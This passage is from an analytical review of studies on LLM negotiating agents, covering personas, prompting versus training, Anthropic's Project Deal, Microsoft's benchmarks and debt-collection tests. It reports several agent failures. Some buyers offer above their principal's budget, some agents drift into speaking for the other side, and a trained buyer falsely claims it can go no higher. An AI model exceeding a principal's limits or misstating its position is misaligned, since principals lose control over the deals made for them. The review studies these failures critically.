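Unlike Jeon and colleagues' personas, the six adjectives for low agreeableness contained no goals. Han and colleagues tested these adjectives in a dispute between a buyer who wants a refund and a seller who wants a bad review removed. Only the buyer had a personality. Every buyer first demanded a full refund, and the researchers measured its concession as 100% minus the percentage refund it was currently asking for.

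Disagreeable buyers conceded less than 10% for most of the conversation. Agreeable buyers, described as kind, cooperative, compassionate, warm, trusting and empathetic, conceded more than 40% by the final turns. The prompt never mentioned how much to concede, so this large difference is the clearest evidence that describing a model's character can be enough to change its offers.

It is weaker evidence that a tough character gets better results. None of the disagreeable buyers reached an agreement, compared with 20% of the agreeable ones, so holding firm won none of them a refund. The agreement rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten negotiations per condition. Disagreeable job candidates in *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025) also closed no deals. The trait may mainly affect whether an agent accepts an offer. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026),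 disagreeable GPT-4o agents moved off their opening offer in 90% of runs but accepted in only 1%.

The refund study also shows that firmness is hard to predict from a description. Buyers whom the researchers described as anxious, moody, insecure and easily stressed conceded less than 10% too, though few principals would choose those words to get a hard bargainer.

### Personality by prompt and by training

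A developer can give a model a character by training it instead of describing the character in a prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *More Than Just Style*, using four small assistant models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. They used a pair of preferences from the Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire. Thinking emphasizes logic and consistency, and Feeling emphasizes personal values and relationships. Neither is a tough persona, but the comparison tests how much a description of character affects bargaining decisions.

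For the prompted version, the researchers added a sentence asking the model to base its decisions on "objective logic and consistency" or on "empathy and personal values". It also told the model to apply the preference silently, which kept tone out of the test. For the trained version, they used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to favour one of two answers to the same request. They trained on 12,159 pairs of answers and swapped the preferred answer in each pair to produce the opposite personality.

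Prompts changed the models' self-descriptions far more than training did. The unmodified Qwen2.5 7B gave Feeling answers to 48% of the questionnaire. Training for Feeling raised that to 57%, and a Feeling prompt raised it to 96%. Its bargaining, however, hardly changed. The model had to accept, counter or walk away from 900 constructed offers of 40% to 90% of the asking price. The unmodified model never walked away, and the model with the Feeling prompt did so 4% of the time.

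Of the four models, only Qwen2.5 3B changed much in this test with training alone or a prompt alone. Llama 3.2 3B walked away in 28% of cases with Feeling training and a Thinking prompt together, but either one alone had almost no effect on it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Qwen2.5 3B walked away from the constructed offers and in a second test that used 351 offer histories from real Craigslist negotiations.

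| Version of Qwen2.5 3B | Constructed offers | Real histories |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 8.9% | 85.2% |
| Thinking prompt | 0% | 4.3% |
| Feeling prompt | 0% | 11.1% |
| Thinking training | 0.9% | 27.4% |
| Feeling training | 28.0% | 99.7% |
| Feeling training, Thinking prompt | 2.3% | 84.1% |
| Thinking training, Feeling prompt | 0% | 0% |

Training the model for Feeling made it walk away more often, but prompting it for Feeling made it walk away less often. A Thinking prompt had almost the same effect as a Feeling prompt, so the content of the description mattered less than its presence. Training largely withstood a contrary instruction in the real histories, where the Thinking prompt cut the unmodified model's walk-away rate from 85% to 4% but lowered the Feeling-trained model's rate only to 84%.

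Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude more generally that trained personality persists under opposing prompts. Across all their tasks, they count the effect of training as retained in 74% of 138 comparisons, but this includes cases where training had no effect to begin with. Seven of the eight comparisons on the constructed offers count as retained, and in at least five of those seven, training had not changed the rate of walking away. The 84% result counts as a reversal because it is just below the unmodified model's 85%.

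Small changes in presentation also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B never walked away from any of the 900 constructed offers. In a separate test with 315 inputs and the same range of offers, its rate of walking away was 80 percentage points higher at the lowest offers than at the highest. None of these tests recorded the size of a counter-offer, so an agent that asked for $1 more and one that asked for $50 more counted as making the same choice. The study can therefore show that a personality affects the decision to leave, but not whether that personality leads to a better price.

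### Words, opening offers and prices

Descriptions of character and tone reliably changed the agents' wording. In the refund dispute, agreeable buyers scored 10.3 on a standard count of positive-emotion words and disagreeable buyers scored 4.6. The disagreeable buyers' offers changed too, so describing a character can also affect offers. But that effect was unpredictable, as the results for anxious buyers and the contrary results for Feeling show. These experiments don't test tone well on its own, because wherever an insulting agent did better, its prompt also contained a goal.

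Final prices moved most clearly when a persona combined a competitive character with an explicit goal of winning or spending less. The best example is Jeon and colleagues' competitive and cunning agents, which stayed tough in both roles and on average across six models. A bare statement of self-interest did less in another experiment by Bianchi and colleagues. They gave GPT-4 buyers a maximum about ten times the seller's cost, so almost any asking price was a bargain. In 41% of games the buyer made a counter-offer *above* the asking price, compared with 11% for buyers with an ordinary maximum. Telling the buyer to be "self-interested" made no significant difference. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 treated meeting the seller in the middle as required, even when the middle was worse for the buyer.

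There is less direct evidence about opening offers. The refund study doesn't test them, because every buyer started from the same demand. In the game printed in Jeon and colleagues' paper, both models chose ambitious openings on their own. The seller chose 80 to give itself room to come down, and the buyer chose 40 to anchor the talks. A model can evidently infer a sensible tactic from a character and a goal, but only a prompt that includes a number, like those for the trucking companies, specifies exactly where to start.

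The opening offer is worth specifying because it affects the final price. When Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-4 bargain with itself in 100 games, the seller's first proposal and the final price had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that higher openings always came with higher prices. Part of that correlation may reflect sellers with higher costs asking for more. In the game of dividing $100, Claude models opened with offers $10 lower on average than GPT models did, further from an even split, and they generally kept more of the money. Neither result required a tough persona.

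## Agents told to press hard that gained little by it

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods and let their owners choose how the agents should bargain, whereas in nearly all the experiments so far, researchers wrote the personas and the goods were imaginary. For a week in December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents trade their belongings in a classified market on Slack, a workplace chat platform. Each person had $100 to spend, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus the value of what they had sold and minus the value of what they had bought.

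### A market run by Claude

Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic used the answers to write a system prompt for each agent. One participant wanted colleagues to think of him as "nice and not a haggler". Another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". A third, Rowan, wanted his agent to play an exasperated cowboy, down on his luck, who would say how much happier each item would make him.

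Software then gave the agents turns at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents bargained in ordinary language, and their owners could not step in or approve deals.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel, with the same people and instructions. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants learned which it was after judging the results of all four. Agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Together, the four markets produced 782 deals, with a median price of $12 and a mean of $20.05.

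The choice of model made a clear difference. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all the deals, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. In one case, Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60 and competing buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and came down to $35. Both agents worked from the same interview, so the model itself affected the opening price.

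The participants hardly noticed the difference between the two models. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A principal's satisfaction is evidently a poor test of whether an agent conceded too much.

### What aggressive instructions changed

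Anthropic had Claude read every interview and judge whether the participant had asked for aggressive negotiation. Sellers who had asked for it got about $6 more per item than other sellers, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference fell to $0.95. Buyers who had asked for aggressive negotiation paid $0.56 more than other buyers. Neither the $0.95 nor the $0.56 difference was statistically significant, and neither was the effect on an item's chance of selling.

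"Not significant" means that chance alone could easily produce a difference of this size, not that the true effect is zero. Anthropic gives a p-value for each estimate, which is the probability of a result at least that far from zero if there were no real effect. The estimate and its p-value together give a rough margin of error. For aggressive buyers, a p-value of 0.778 puts the estimate 0.28 standard errors from zero. One standard error is therefore about $1.99, and a 95% interval extends about $3.90 either side of the estimate. The table shows each result with its interval, calculated the same way, in brackets.

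| Comparison | Chance that an item sells | Price a seller gets | Price a buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive instructions, against none | +5.2 points (−8 to +18) | +$0.95 (−$0.76 to +$2.66) | +$0.56 (−$3.33 to +$4.45) |
| Opus, against Haiku | +6.6 points (−0.2 to +13.5) | +$2.68 (+$0.26 to +$5.10) | −$2.45 (−$4.42 to −$0.48) |

The data are compatible with aggressive instructions saving a buyer $3.33 on a purchase, about a sixth of the average price, and equally compatible with them costing a buyer even more than that. The $2.45 that Opus saved its buyers is well within that range. Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than prompting, and the central estimates support this. But the two buyer effects differ by $3.01, and if the estimates are independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 18% of the time.

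### Styles that people chose for themselves

Only the comparison between Opus and Haiku is a proper experiment, because Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets but participants chose their own negotiating styles. Each participant's instructions also stayed the same in all four markets, so no agent sold the same owner's ruby aggressively in one market and gently in another.

This makes the $26 difference in asking prices hard to interpret. People who ask for hard bargaining may own more valuable things, in which case Anthropic was right to adjust for it. Or they may ask more for similar things. In Bianchi and colleagues' games, higher opening prices went with higher final prices. If the same happened here, the adjustment removed part of the benefit of being tough, though that benefit came from the owner's asking price and not from how the agent bargained.

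A smaller problem with the adjusted figure is that Anthropic reports it in dollars but describes the underlying outcome as the fraction of the gap between the asking price and the seller's minimum that the agent captured.

The results are also uncertain because Claude classified each person's interview only as aggressive or not, so a request to lowball and a milder request to be firm could count as the same instruction. Classification mistakes would usually make a real effect look smaller. Half of the deals were also for $12 or less, which left only a few dollars for any bargaining style to win.

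Every counterpart was also Claude, and an aggressive Claude buyer may do better or worse against a person or another company's model than against a Claude seller bargaining for a colleague. Other research gives some reason to expect aggressive instructions to have an effect. Jeon and colleagues assigned the personas themselves, and their competitive persona raised a buyer's share of the surplus by 23 points. Anthropic also acknowledges some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform.

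Anyone who wants a tough agent most needs to know whether the aggressive agents made tougher offers. Anthropic doubts that these agents failed to follow instructions, and points to Rowan's agent, which kept up its cowboy act throughout. But an agent can talk like a cowboy without changing its prices, so this example doesn't show whether the offers were tougher.

The cowboy, for example, bought a broken folding bicycle after saying in its public request for a bike that it had "up to $100" to spend. The owner's agent suggested around $75, the cowboy offered $55, the owner's agent proposed $65, and the cowboy accepted. In another of the four markets, Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. If Haiku respected the owner's minimum, that minimum was at most $38, so the cowboy paid at least $27 more than the owner needed. The Opus seller might still have refused $38, though.

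Rowan had asked for a longing cowboy, not a hard bargainer, so his agent did not disobey him. But the example shows that an agent's faithfulness to a style is not evidence that it bargains firmly. Anthropic's analysis covers sales and prices, but not the size of opening offers or concessions. The aggressive agents may have bargained harder and gained little, or they may have only sounded tougher while making much the same offers as the other agents.

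### Asking for advocacy instead of a character

Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench, published in May 2026, avoids two of these problems. The researchers decided which agents got extra instructions, and every agent faced the same counterpart, Google's Gemini 3 Flash at a medium reasoning setting. The tested agents ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

In the calendar task, an agent manages its principal's diary for a day and receives a meeting request. It knows how much the principal values each time slot, from 0 to 1. The other side's preferences are the reverse. At least three slots are free on both calendars, and the first request always clashes with something. Suppose the free slots are worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the principal. Booking the 0.9 slot gives an outcome optimality of 1, the 0.5 slot gives 0.5 and the 0.1 slot gives 0, although all three count as a successfully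 arranged meeting.

In the marketplace task, the agent buys a single product, and outcome optimality is its share of the surplus. The seller always opens above the buyer's maximum, so the buyer has to bring the price down to reach a deal within its limit. The counterpart makes the first proposal in both tasks, and the talks last at most ten rounds.

Microsoft tested each model with two prompts. The basic one described only the agent's role and tools. The "defensive" one also told the agent to consult every available source and advocate for the best possible outcome for the user. Microsoft's user guide for the benchmark, *Running benchmarks*, lists similar optional instructions, including one to push back and persist on the user's behalf and another to maximize the user's outcome. None of these instructions gives the agent a character, a rude tone or an opening price. They set a goal and add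 some loose tactical advice, so the benchmark tests whether asking for effort helps. It doesn't test the effect of a tough persona.

The defensive prompt helped a little. GPT-5.4 improved the most, with its score rising by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the marketplace. GPT-4.1's scores barely changed in either. On a bargaining range of $60 to $100, an extra 0.12 would save the buyer $4.80. Most models still scored at or near zero in the marketplace with the defensive prompt, according to Microsoft's summary of the project. Nearly all the negotiations ended in a deal, and the seller got almost the whole surplus.

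### Careless buyers and diligent ones

Microsoft's second measure, due diligence, assesses an agent's effort by comparing each of its actions with what a fixed set of rules would have done in the same position. The rules describe a sensible advocate, who gathers information before acting, opens with a proposal that favours the principal, and concedes only after better options have run out. The score is the fraction of the agent's decisions that match the rules.

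Agents fall into four classes, depending on whether they score high (0.5 or more) on each measure. A *robust* agent bargains diligently and gets a good outcome. A *lucky* agent gets a good outcome without bargaining diligently, perhaps because it accepted a first offer that happened to be generous. A *negligent* agent scores low on both measures, and an *ineffective* agent bargains diligently but gets a poor outcome.

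The calendar examples all come from GPT-4.1, which negotiated differently in each. In one, it proposed its principal's favourite slot, refused a conflicting time and then held out for the second-best slot. In another, it proposed the favourite slot first but soon gave in. In a third, it accepted the first request without checking the calendar and double-booked its principal. Overall, it was robust in 63% of calendar tasks, compared with 90% for Gemini 3 Flash.

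Microsoft also says that calendar agents settled below the midpoint on average, which is hard to reconcile with that 90%. If nine in ten outcomes are at 0.5 or better, the average is at least 0.45, and it can be below 0.5 only if almost all of those outcomes are very close to the midpoint. The two statements may describe different mixes of models and prompts.

In the marketplace, GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of tasks. The other three models were ineffective in roughly 90%, meaning that they negotiated much as the rules recommended but still got a poor price. Microsoft attributes this ineffectiveness to a lack of ability rather than a lack of care. It is more worrying for a principal than negligence, because a transcript full of counter-offers and polite refusals would look like good work.

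Another possible explanation is that an agent followed the rules on when to counter and when to accept but still made each concession too large. The seller may also have been so stubborn that hardly any buyer would have done better in ten rounds, in which case the buyers did not over-concede. Running a program that bargains strictly by the rules against Gemini 3 Flash would help test the second explanation. If the program also finished near zero, the low scores would be due more to the seller than to the buyers.

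Microsoft notes that its scoring treats all counterparts alike, even though a person may not want an agent to push a senior executive for the last half-hour of convenience. The Anthropic employee who didn't want to look like a haggler had the same concern. Such a principal may willingly accept a low share of the surplus, but one who asked for the best possible outcome has not agreed to that.

### Taking the first proposal

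An agent can also get a worse deal by never looking for a second offer. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, an earlier project, simulated a market with 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants and home-improvement firms. Customer agents searched for businesses, asked about prices and amenities, and paid for the proposal they preferred. Their score was the value of what they bought minus the price.

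When several proposals were available, most models took the first one. GPT-4o did so every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 93.3% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 86.7%. All three percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so each may rest on as few as 15 purchases. The differences between models therefore mean little, but the overall pattern is too strong to be chance. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), the project's paper, estimates that this bias made responding quickly 10 to 30 times more advantageous to businesses than offering better quality.

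These customers weren't told to bargain hard, and accepting a first proposal isn't necessarily a concession. But the habit weakens their bargaining position, because a buyer with no rival proposal has less reason to refuse a poor price.

Giving agents more search results did not reliably help either. When Microsoft raised the number of results from 3 to 100, most models still contacted only a few businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred, but the total value its customers received fell from about 1,700 to 1,350. For Claude Sonnet 4's customers, the total fell from 1,800 to 600, partly because the model often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Telling an agent to shop around would therefore help only if the agent can compare what it finds.

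### One marketplace task, two opposite results

Results from Microsoft's own researchers cast serious doubt on the near-zero marketplace scores. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapted the same marketplace task as part of a project to train a small model to negotiate. Their GPT-4.1 buyers scored 0.804 on average, whereas GPT-4.1 had scored below 0.5 in at least 95% of marketplace tasks in SocialReasoning-Bench. GPT-5.1 scored 0.767 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.727, while GPT-5.5 captured nearly the whole bargaining range, with a score of 0.985.

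Scoring does not explain the gap. Hua and colleagues also score the buyer's share of the surplus and give zero for a deal above the buyer's maximum. They count an impasse as zero, which could only lower their scores. Nearly all of the original negotiations ended in a deal, so impasses can't account for those results.

The sellers are a more likely cause. SocialReasoning-Bench used a single seller throughout, while Hua and colleagues tested their final model against three opponents, with ten scenarios and five trials against each. GPT-5.5's score of 0.985 suggests that Hua and colleagues' sellers will drop almost to their minimum price for a capable buyer. The same model scored 60.6% against the rule-based counterparts in TERMS-Bench, which don't concede as fully. But Hua and colleagues' sellers didn't concede that much to every buyer. A small untrained assistant model, which typically opened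 at about 96% of its own maximum, scored only 0.174.

Softer sellers probably don't fully explain the result. The original GPT-4.1 buyer was negligent, and a buyer who takes the first affordable price would usually do poorly even against a soft seller. To average 0.804 in the new version, GPT-4.1 must normally have made low offers or waited for large price cuts, so something in that version seems to have made it bargain differently.

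The instructions could have caused this, but advocacy alone probably didn't, because adding it barely affected GPT-4.1 in the original test. Another possible cause is the new interface Hua and colleagues built, which sends the agent a stream of events and lists the actions available at each decision. A model may counter more often when it sees countering listed as an option. The round limit may matter too, since the original tests stopped after ten rounds and the benchmark's software allows 20 by default. The software also lets the user choose the seller's model. Running Hua and colleagues' version with Gemini 3 Flash as the seller, and everything else unchanged, would show how much of the gap comes from the seller.

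GPT-5.4's scores vary almost as widely between tests. It scored near zero in SocialReasoning-Bench before it received the extra instructions, earned a reward of 0.40 as a buyer in Liu and colleagues' tests, and scored 53.1% in TERMS-Bench. All three tests used high or maximum reasoning, so a weaker reasoning setting does not explain the differences.

The meaning of a score can also depend heavily on the seller's opening price. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which has agents run an online business for a simulated year, a buyer who accepts every supplier's opening quote already scores 0.50. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.596 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.811, so bargaining added about 0.10 and 0.31 of the bargaining range. In SocialReasoning-Bench, a buyer who accepted the opening price would score zero. An agent that scores 0.55 has therefore gained only 0.05 by bargaining in E-Commerce Bench, but has won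 more than half of the range in SocialReasoning-Bench, starting from a price the buyer could not afford.

*E-Commerce Bench* also gives some evidence that results do not depend only on the counterpart. Average scores differed by only 0.051 across its six types of supplier, compared with 0.204 across models. But those six types share one benchmark's rules and may be far more alike than Gemini 3 Flash and the sellers that Hua and colleagues used.

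The claim that leading models give away nearly everything in a marketplace therefore holds for one seller in one set-up. GPT-5.4's gain of 0.12 from the defensive prompt is better supported, because Microsoft changed the instructions and kept the seller the same. But the size of that gain may also depend on the seller, because a buyer told to persist can win much more from a seller that concedes at the second request than from one that won't concede.

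## Giving way to refusal, pleading and insult

An instruction to persist matters only once the counterpart has refused something. After the seller rejects the buyer's position, the buyer has to choose its next move. An agent is talked down if it concedes even though the refusal gave it no good reason to.

### After the first refusal

When the cologne seller refused $50 and asked for $60, the buyer jumped straight to its $56 limit. A firm buyer could have repeated its offer, or rejected the $60 and waited, using one of its six rounds. It could also have explained its offer, for instance by pointing to a shop that sells the bottle for $48, or walked away. If the sale had covered more than the price, it could have offered a trade, such as $53 in return for free delivery.

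Liu and colleagues ran the same sale with a copy of the model that they had trained on the prices it achieved. This buyer opened at $10. The seller answered that it couldn't go below $30, the buyer offered $25, and the seller asked for $35. The buyer then offered $30, said it could go no higher, and got the bottle, keeping 79% of the surplus.

The trained buyer also conceded after each refusal, first by $15 and then by $5. It had to raise its opening offer to get a deal, because $10 was below the seller's cost of $23.24. The seller's claim about $30 was false but still useful to the buyer, because a seller that names $30 as its floor will probably take $30. The buyer's own claim was also false, since it had another $26 to spend.

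### Information and pressure

Whether a refusal justifies a higher offer depends on what the buyer can infer from it. Suppose a buyer offers $70 for a chair and thinks the seller's minimum is equally likely to be $60 or $80. A seller who needs $80 will always refuse. A seller who needs $60 might refuse half the time, hoping for more. Out of 100 such negotiations, 50 refusals would come from $80 sellers and 25 from $60 sellers, so a refusal raises the chance that the minimum is $80 from one half to two thirds. A higher offer may now be sensible.

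If the seller adds that only a fool would offer $70, and both kinds of seller are equally likely to say so, the insult only adds pressure and the chance stays at two thirds. The same test applies to pleading. "I lost my job" is information if it is true and people with jobs rarely say it, but a plea that every counterpart would make gives no information about this one.

Real messages often combine pressure with useful information. An angry seller may be closer to walking out, which would be a reason to concede a little even if the anger reveals nothing about the seller's minimum price. A seller's habit of refusing every first offer also reveals nothing about that minimum, but a buyer who recognises the habit knows to wait.

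### Sellers that beg, insult or refuse

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues tested buyers against three difficult sellers, all the same Qwen model with an extra paragraph in the prompt. The begging seller was told to act extremely sad and desperate and plead for a better deal at every turn. The insulting seller was told to use threats and harsh language. The unyielding seller was told to refuse almost every offer and praise its own position, and was the only one given an instruction about what to accept. The buyers had the same instructions as in the cologne sale, with no tough persona.

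The study's main score, the reward, is the buyer's share of the surplus for a deal within the buyer's budget and zero for an impasse. An offer above the budget or a reply in the wrong format ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. The bargained ratio is the surplus share without these penalties. The table gives the average reward, with the bargained ratio in brackets. The three models in the middle rows are general-purpose reasoning models.

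| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen | 0.766 (0.839) | 0.695 (0.699) | 0.499 (0.501) | 0.117 (0.133) |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 (0.438) | 0.380 (0.419) | 0.227 (0.238) | 0.026 (0.034) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.342 (0.370) | 0.290 (0.336) | 0.067 (0.110) | −0.069 (0.008) |
| DeepSeek V3.1, thinking | 0.324 (0.327) | 0.283 (0.294) | 0.073 (0.104) | −0.019 (0.007) |
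| Untrained Qwen | 0.013 (0.239) | −0.017 (0.150) | −0.158 (0.045) | −0.369 (0.000) |

The GPT-5.4 figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its summary gives lower rewards for the same model, 0.126 against the insulting seller and −0.001 against the unyielding one. The summary does not explain the difference, so the trained buyer's bargained ratio against the unyielding seller is either four or eight times GPT-5.4's.

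The definition of the bargained ratio also conflicts with the published results. Liu and colleagues say that the ratio covers only completed deals. The trained buyer closed 40% of its negotiations with the unyielding seller, so if its ratio of 0.133 were its average share in those deals, its reward could have been at most 0.053. The published reward of 0.117 requires an average share of at least 0.29 in the completed deals, so the ratios for this seller must be averages over all negotiations, with impasses counted as zero.

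The low scores could therefore come from bad deals or from negotiations that ended without one. To separate the two, the next table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal and, in brackets, the percentage in which the buyer offered more than its budget.

| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen | 92% (0%) | 77% (0%) | 73% (0%) | 40% (1%) |
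| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92% (0%) | 89% (0%) | 64% (0%) | 7% (0%) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 91% (0%) | 83% (1%) | 63% (2%) | 8% (5%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1, thinking | 92% (0%) | 83% (0%) | 58% (1%) | 4% (2%) |
| Untrained Qwen | 73% (10%) | 59% (8%) | 35% (19%) | 1% (37%) |

Liu and colleagues' statement that the other models "collapse under pressure" is misleading for the reasoning models facing the unyielding seller. GPT-5.4 scored near zero because 93% of its negotiations ended without a deal. In the few deals it made, its share averaged at least 39%. It may have raised its offers considerably in the failed negotiations, but the published figures don't show that.

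The untrained Qwen model offered more than its budget in 10% of negotiations with the ordinary seller and 37% with the unyielding one. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 16% to 52%. These buyers exceeded their principals' limits even though the unyielding seller's refusals gave them almost no information about its costs. Part of the increase may be due to longer negotiations, which give a buyer more chances to make a mistake.

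Pleading had much less effect. Liu and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' low shares against the begging seller to "artificial empathy", but GPT-5.4 did almost as badly against the ordinary seller, a difference of 0.02 that is within the margin of error. Kimi and DeepSeek lost 0.05 and 0.04. The trained buyer lost the most, 0.07, because of impasses. In the deals it closed with the begging seller, its share was at least 91%, compared with 84% against the ordinary seller.

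When the seller was insulting, the models closed fewer deals and got worse terms. Kimi's share in the deals it closed fell from 37% to about 17%, and DeepSeek's from 33% to about 18%. These figures assume that the ratios for the insulting seller, like the others, are averages over all negotiations. If they cover only completed deals, both shares fell further.

However, those buyers may have been reacting to tougher offers rather than the insults. A model playing a mean seller may also hold out for more, just as the disagreeable buyers in the refund study conceded less without being told to. In TERMS-Bench, where wording couldn't affect the counterpart's prices, messages that reflected the counterpart's stance lowered the models' results by about 7 points at most.

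### Aggressive faces

*Kiss up, Kick down* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an older study, tested the effect of appearance without insults. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku were given pictures of fantasy characters to represent them in a game where one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The models had rated how aggressive each character looked on a scale from 1 to 7, and their ratings largely agreed with people's.

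In the main test, two copies of the same model took turns proposing over four rounds. Each saw its own picture and its opponent's. When GPT-4o had one of the mildest pictures, it asked for an average of $57.11 against an equally mild opponent and $51.77 against one of the most aggressive. When it had one of the most aggressive pictures, it asked for $68.90 against a mild opponent and $63.77 against an aggressive one. The lowest offer it accepted also fell by about $0.96 for each extra point of aggressiveness in the opponent's picture.

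The amounts GPT-4o asked for are better evidence of submission than the amounts it accepted. Aggressive-looking opponents demanded more for themselves and so offered less, which would tend to lower the smallest offer accepted even if GPT-4o ignored the picture. The picture also gave some information about what the opponent would demand.

Overall, Claude 3 Haiku's proposals did not depend on its opponent's picture. After a rejection, though, it asked for slightly less if the opponent looked aggressive, and the lowest offer it accepted fell by about $0.35 per point. Both effects were very small compared with the ordinary variation in its play.

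In a separate test, Sun and colleagues gave only the model a picture of its character and had the opponent follow a script. Both models asked for more when their character looked aggressive, but they were also more willing to accept an offer of only 25%. Although accepting is reasonable when the alternative is nothing, the aggressive persona did not make the models hold out for more.

### Collecting debts

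Debt collection makes it harder to tell information from pressure, because a debtor's story of hardship may be true. In *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models act for a creditor and negotiate four terms with a simulated debtor: the discount, the share to pay immediately, the deadline for that payment and the number of monthly instalments. The creditor could not see the debtor's income or assets. In its prompt, the researchers warned that debtors may exaggerate and told it to be firm on discounts, "usually 0%", and to seek a first payment of at least a quarter of the debt.

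Two finance professionals did the same task with the same instructions. The table compares their average results with those of five of the 14 models. The last column shows how many days over the next two years the debtor would spend in the worst of five financial tiers (assets below 2,000 yuan).

| Creditor | Debt recovered | Days to recover a quarter | Days to recover everything | Debtor's days in worst tier |
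|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 98.5% | 17 | 261 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 27 | 297 | 6.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.3% | 35 | 312 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.1% | 38 | 348 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.0% | 51 | 399 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.2% | 46 | 437 | 2.8 |

All 14 models recovered less than the professionals and took longer. This is among the most direct evidence of over-concession, since people with the same instructions got better terms from similar debtors. However, the comparison is narrow because it included only two professionals.

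If generous creditors were responding to real hardship, their debtors should have ended up better off. Some did. Qwen2.5 7B conceded the most, and its debtors spent the fewest days in the worst tier of the five. But GPT-4o recovered less than the professionals, and more slowly, while its debtors stayed in the worst tier longer than theirs. Its concessions evidently didn't go where they would help most. Wang and colleagues suggest that models either misjudged the debtors' finances or chose the easiest route to an agreement.

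Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone is unique*, tested 16 models as debt collectors against simulated debtors with personalities based on 1,000 real collection conversations. For each type of debtor, they report the agreement rate and the recovery rate, which is the average share of the debt recovered, counting failed talks as zero. Dividing the recovery rate by the agreement rate gives the average share recovered in completed deals, and therefore the average discount.

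| Debtor | Talks ending in a deal | Average discount in those deals | Instalments the debtor could afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 52.8% | 6.2% | 97.4% |
| Avoidant | 65.1% | 3.6% | 95.6% |
| Helpless | 80.4% | 4.2% | 90.7% |
| Cooperative | 86.1% | 3.1% | 99.6% |

Confrontational debtors who settled got twice the discount of cooperative ones. They also got larger discounts than helpless debtors, whose instalments were the most likely to be unaffordable. This looks like a reward for hostility, but the difference could also come from who settled. Nearly half of the confrontational debtors never agreed to anything, and those who did may have been the ones offered large discounts.

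Yang and colleagues conclude that models "frequently over-concede", but they give no human results for comparison. The collectors also lost far more to failed talks than to discounts. Across all debtors, they failed to recover 37.6% of the debt, with 34.6 percentage points lost to failed talks and 3.0 to discounts. These figures do not reflect small first payments or long repayment periods.

OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, closed 73.9% of its talks, compared with 89.0% for GPT-4o, but the average discount in completed deals was 3.9% for both. It was too rigid with debtors who became hostile or evasive. Yang and colleagues found that it often kept asking them factual questions, and the talks broke down.

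### Taking the other side's part

An agent can also lose its position by starting to talk as if it represented the other side. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) at the software company Salesforce studied this behavior by pairing customer agents with agents selling hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. In one conversation, a Gemini 2.5 Pro customer had just booked a room at $140 when it told the hotel's agent, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!"

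GPT-4o classified more than 2,500 completed conversations by whether either agent had dropped its role. Its labels matched those of human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150. The rate of role loss ranged from 5% when GPT-5 played the customer to 70% when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The exact rates depend on which model is the judge. On another sample, GPT-4o labeled 28% of conversations as role loss, while GPT-4.1 labeled 46%.

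Reasoning models did this in 32.8% of conversations, only slightly less often than models without reasoning, at 37.7%. The rate barely changed with reasoning effort, at 32.7% for low, 32.8% for medium and 32.9% for high. In their reasoning, the models rarely checked which side they were meant to represent. Shekkizhar and colleagues think this behavior is related to sycophancy, the tendency of assistant models to agree with their users.

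Agents usually lost their role late, around the eighth turn, so a short test could miss it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of role loss was still 64% or more when it was explicitly reminded that it represented only the customer. A reply format that made the agent state its role every time cut the average rate to 9%, although the researchers tested it only on OpenAI and Anthropic models.

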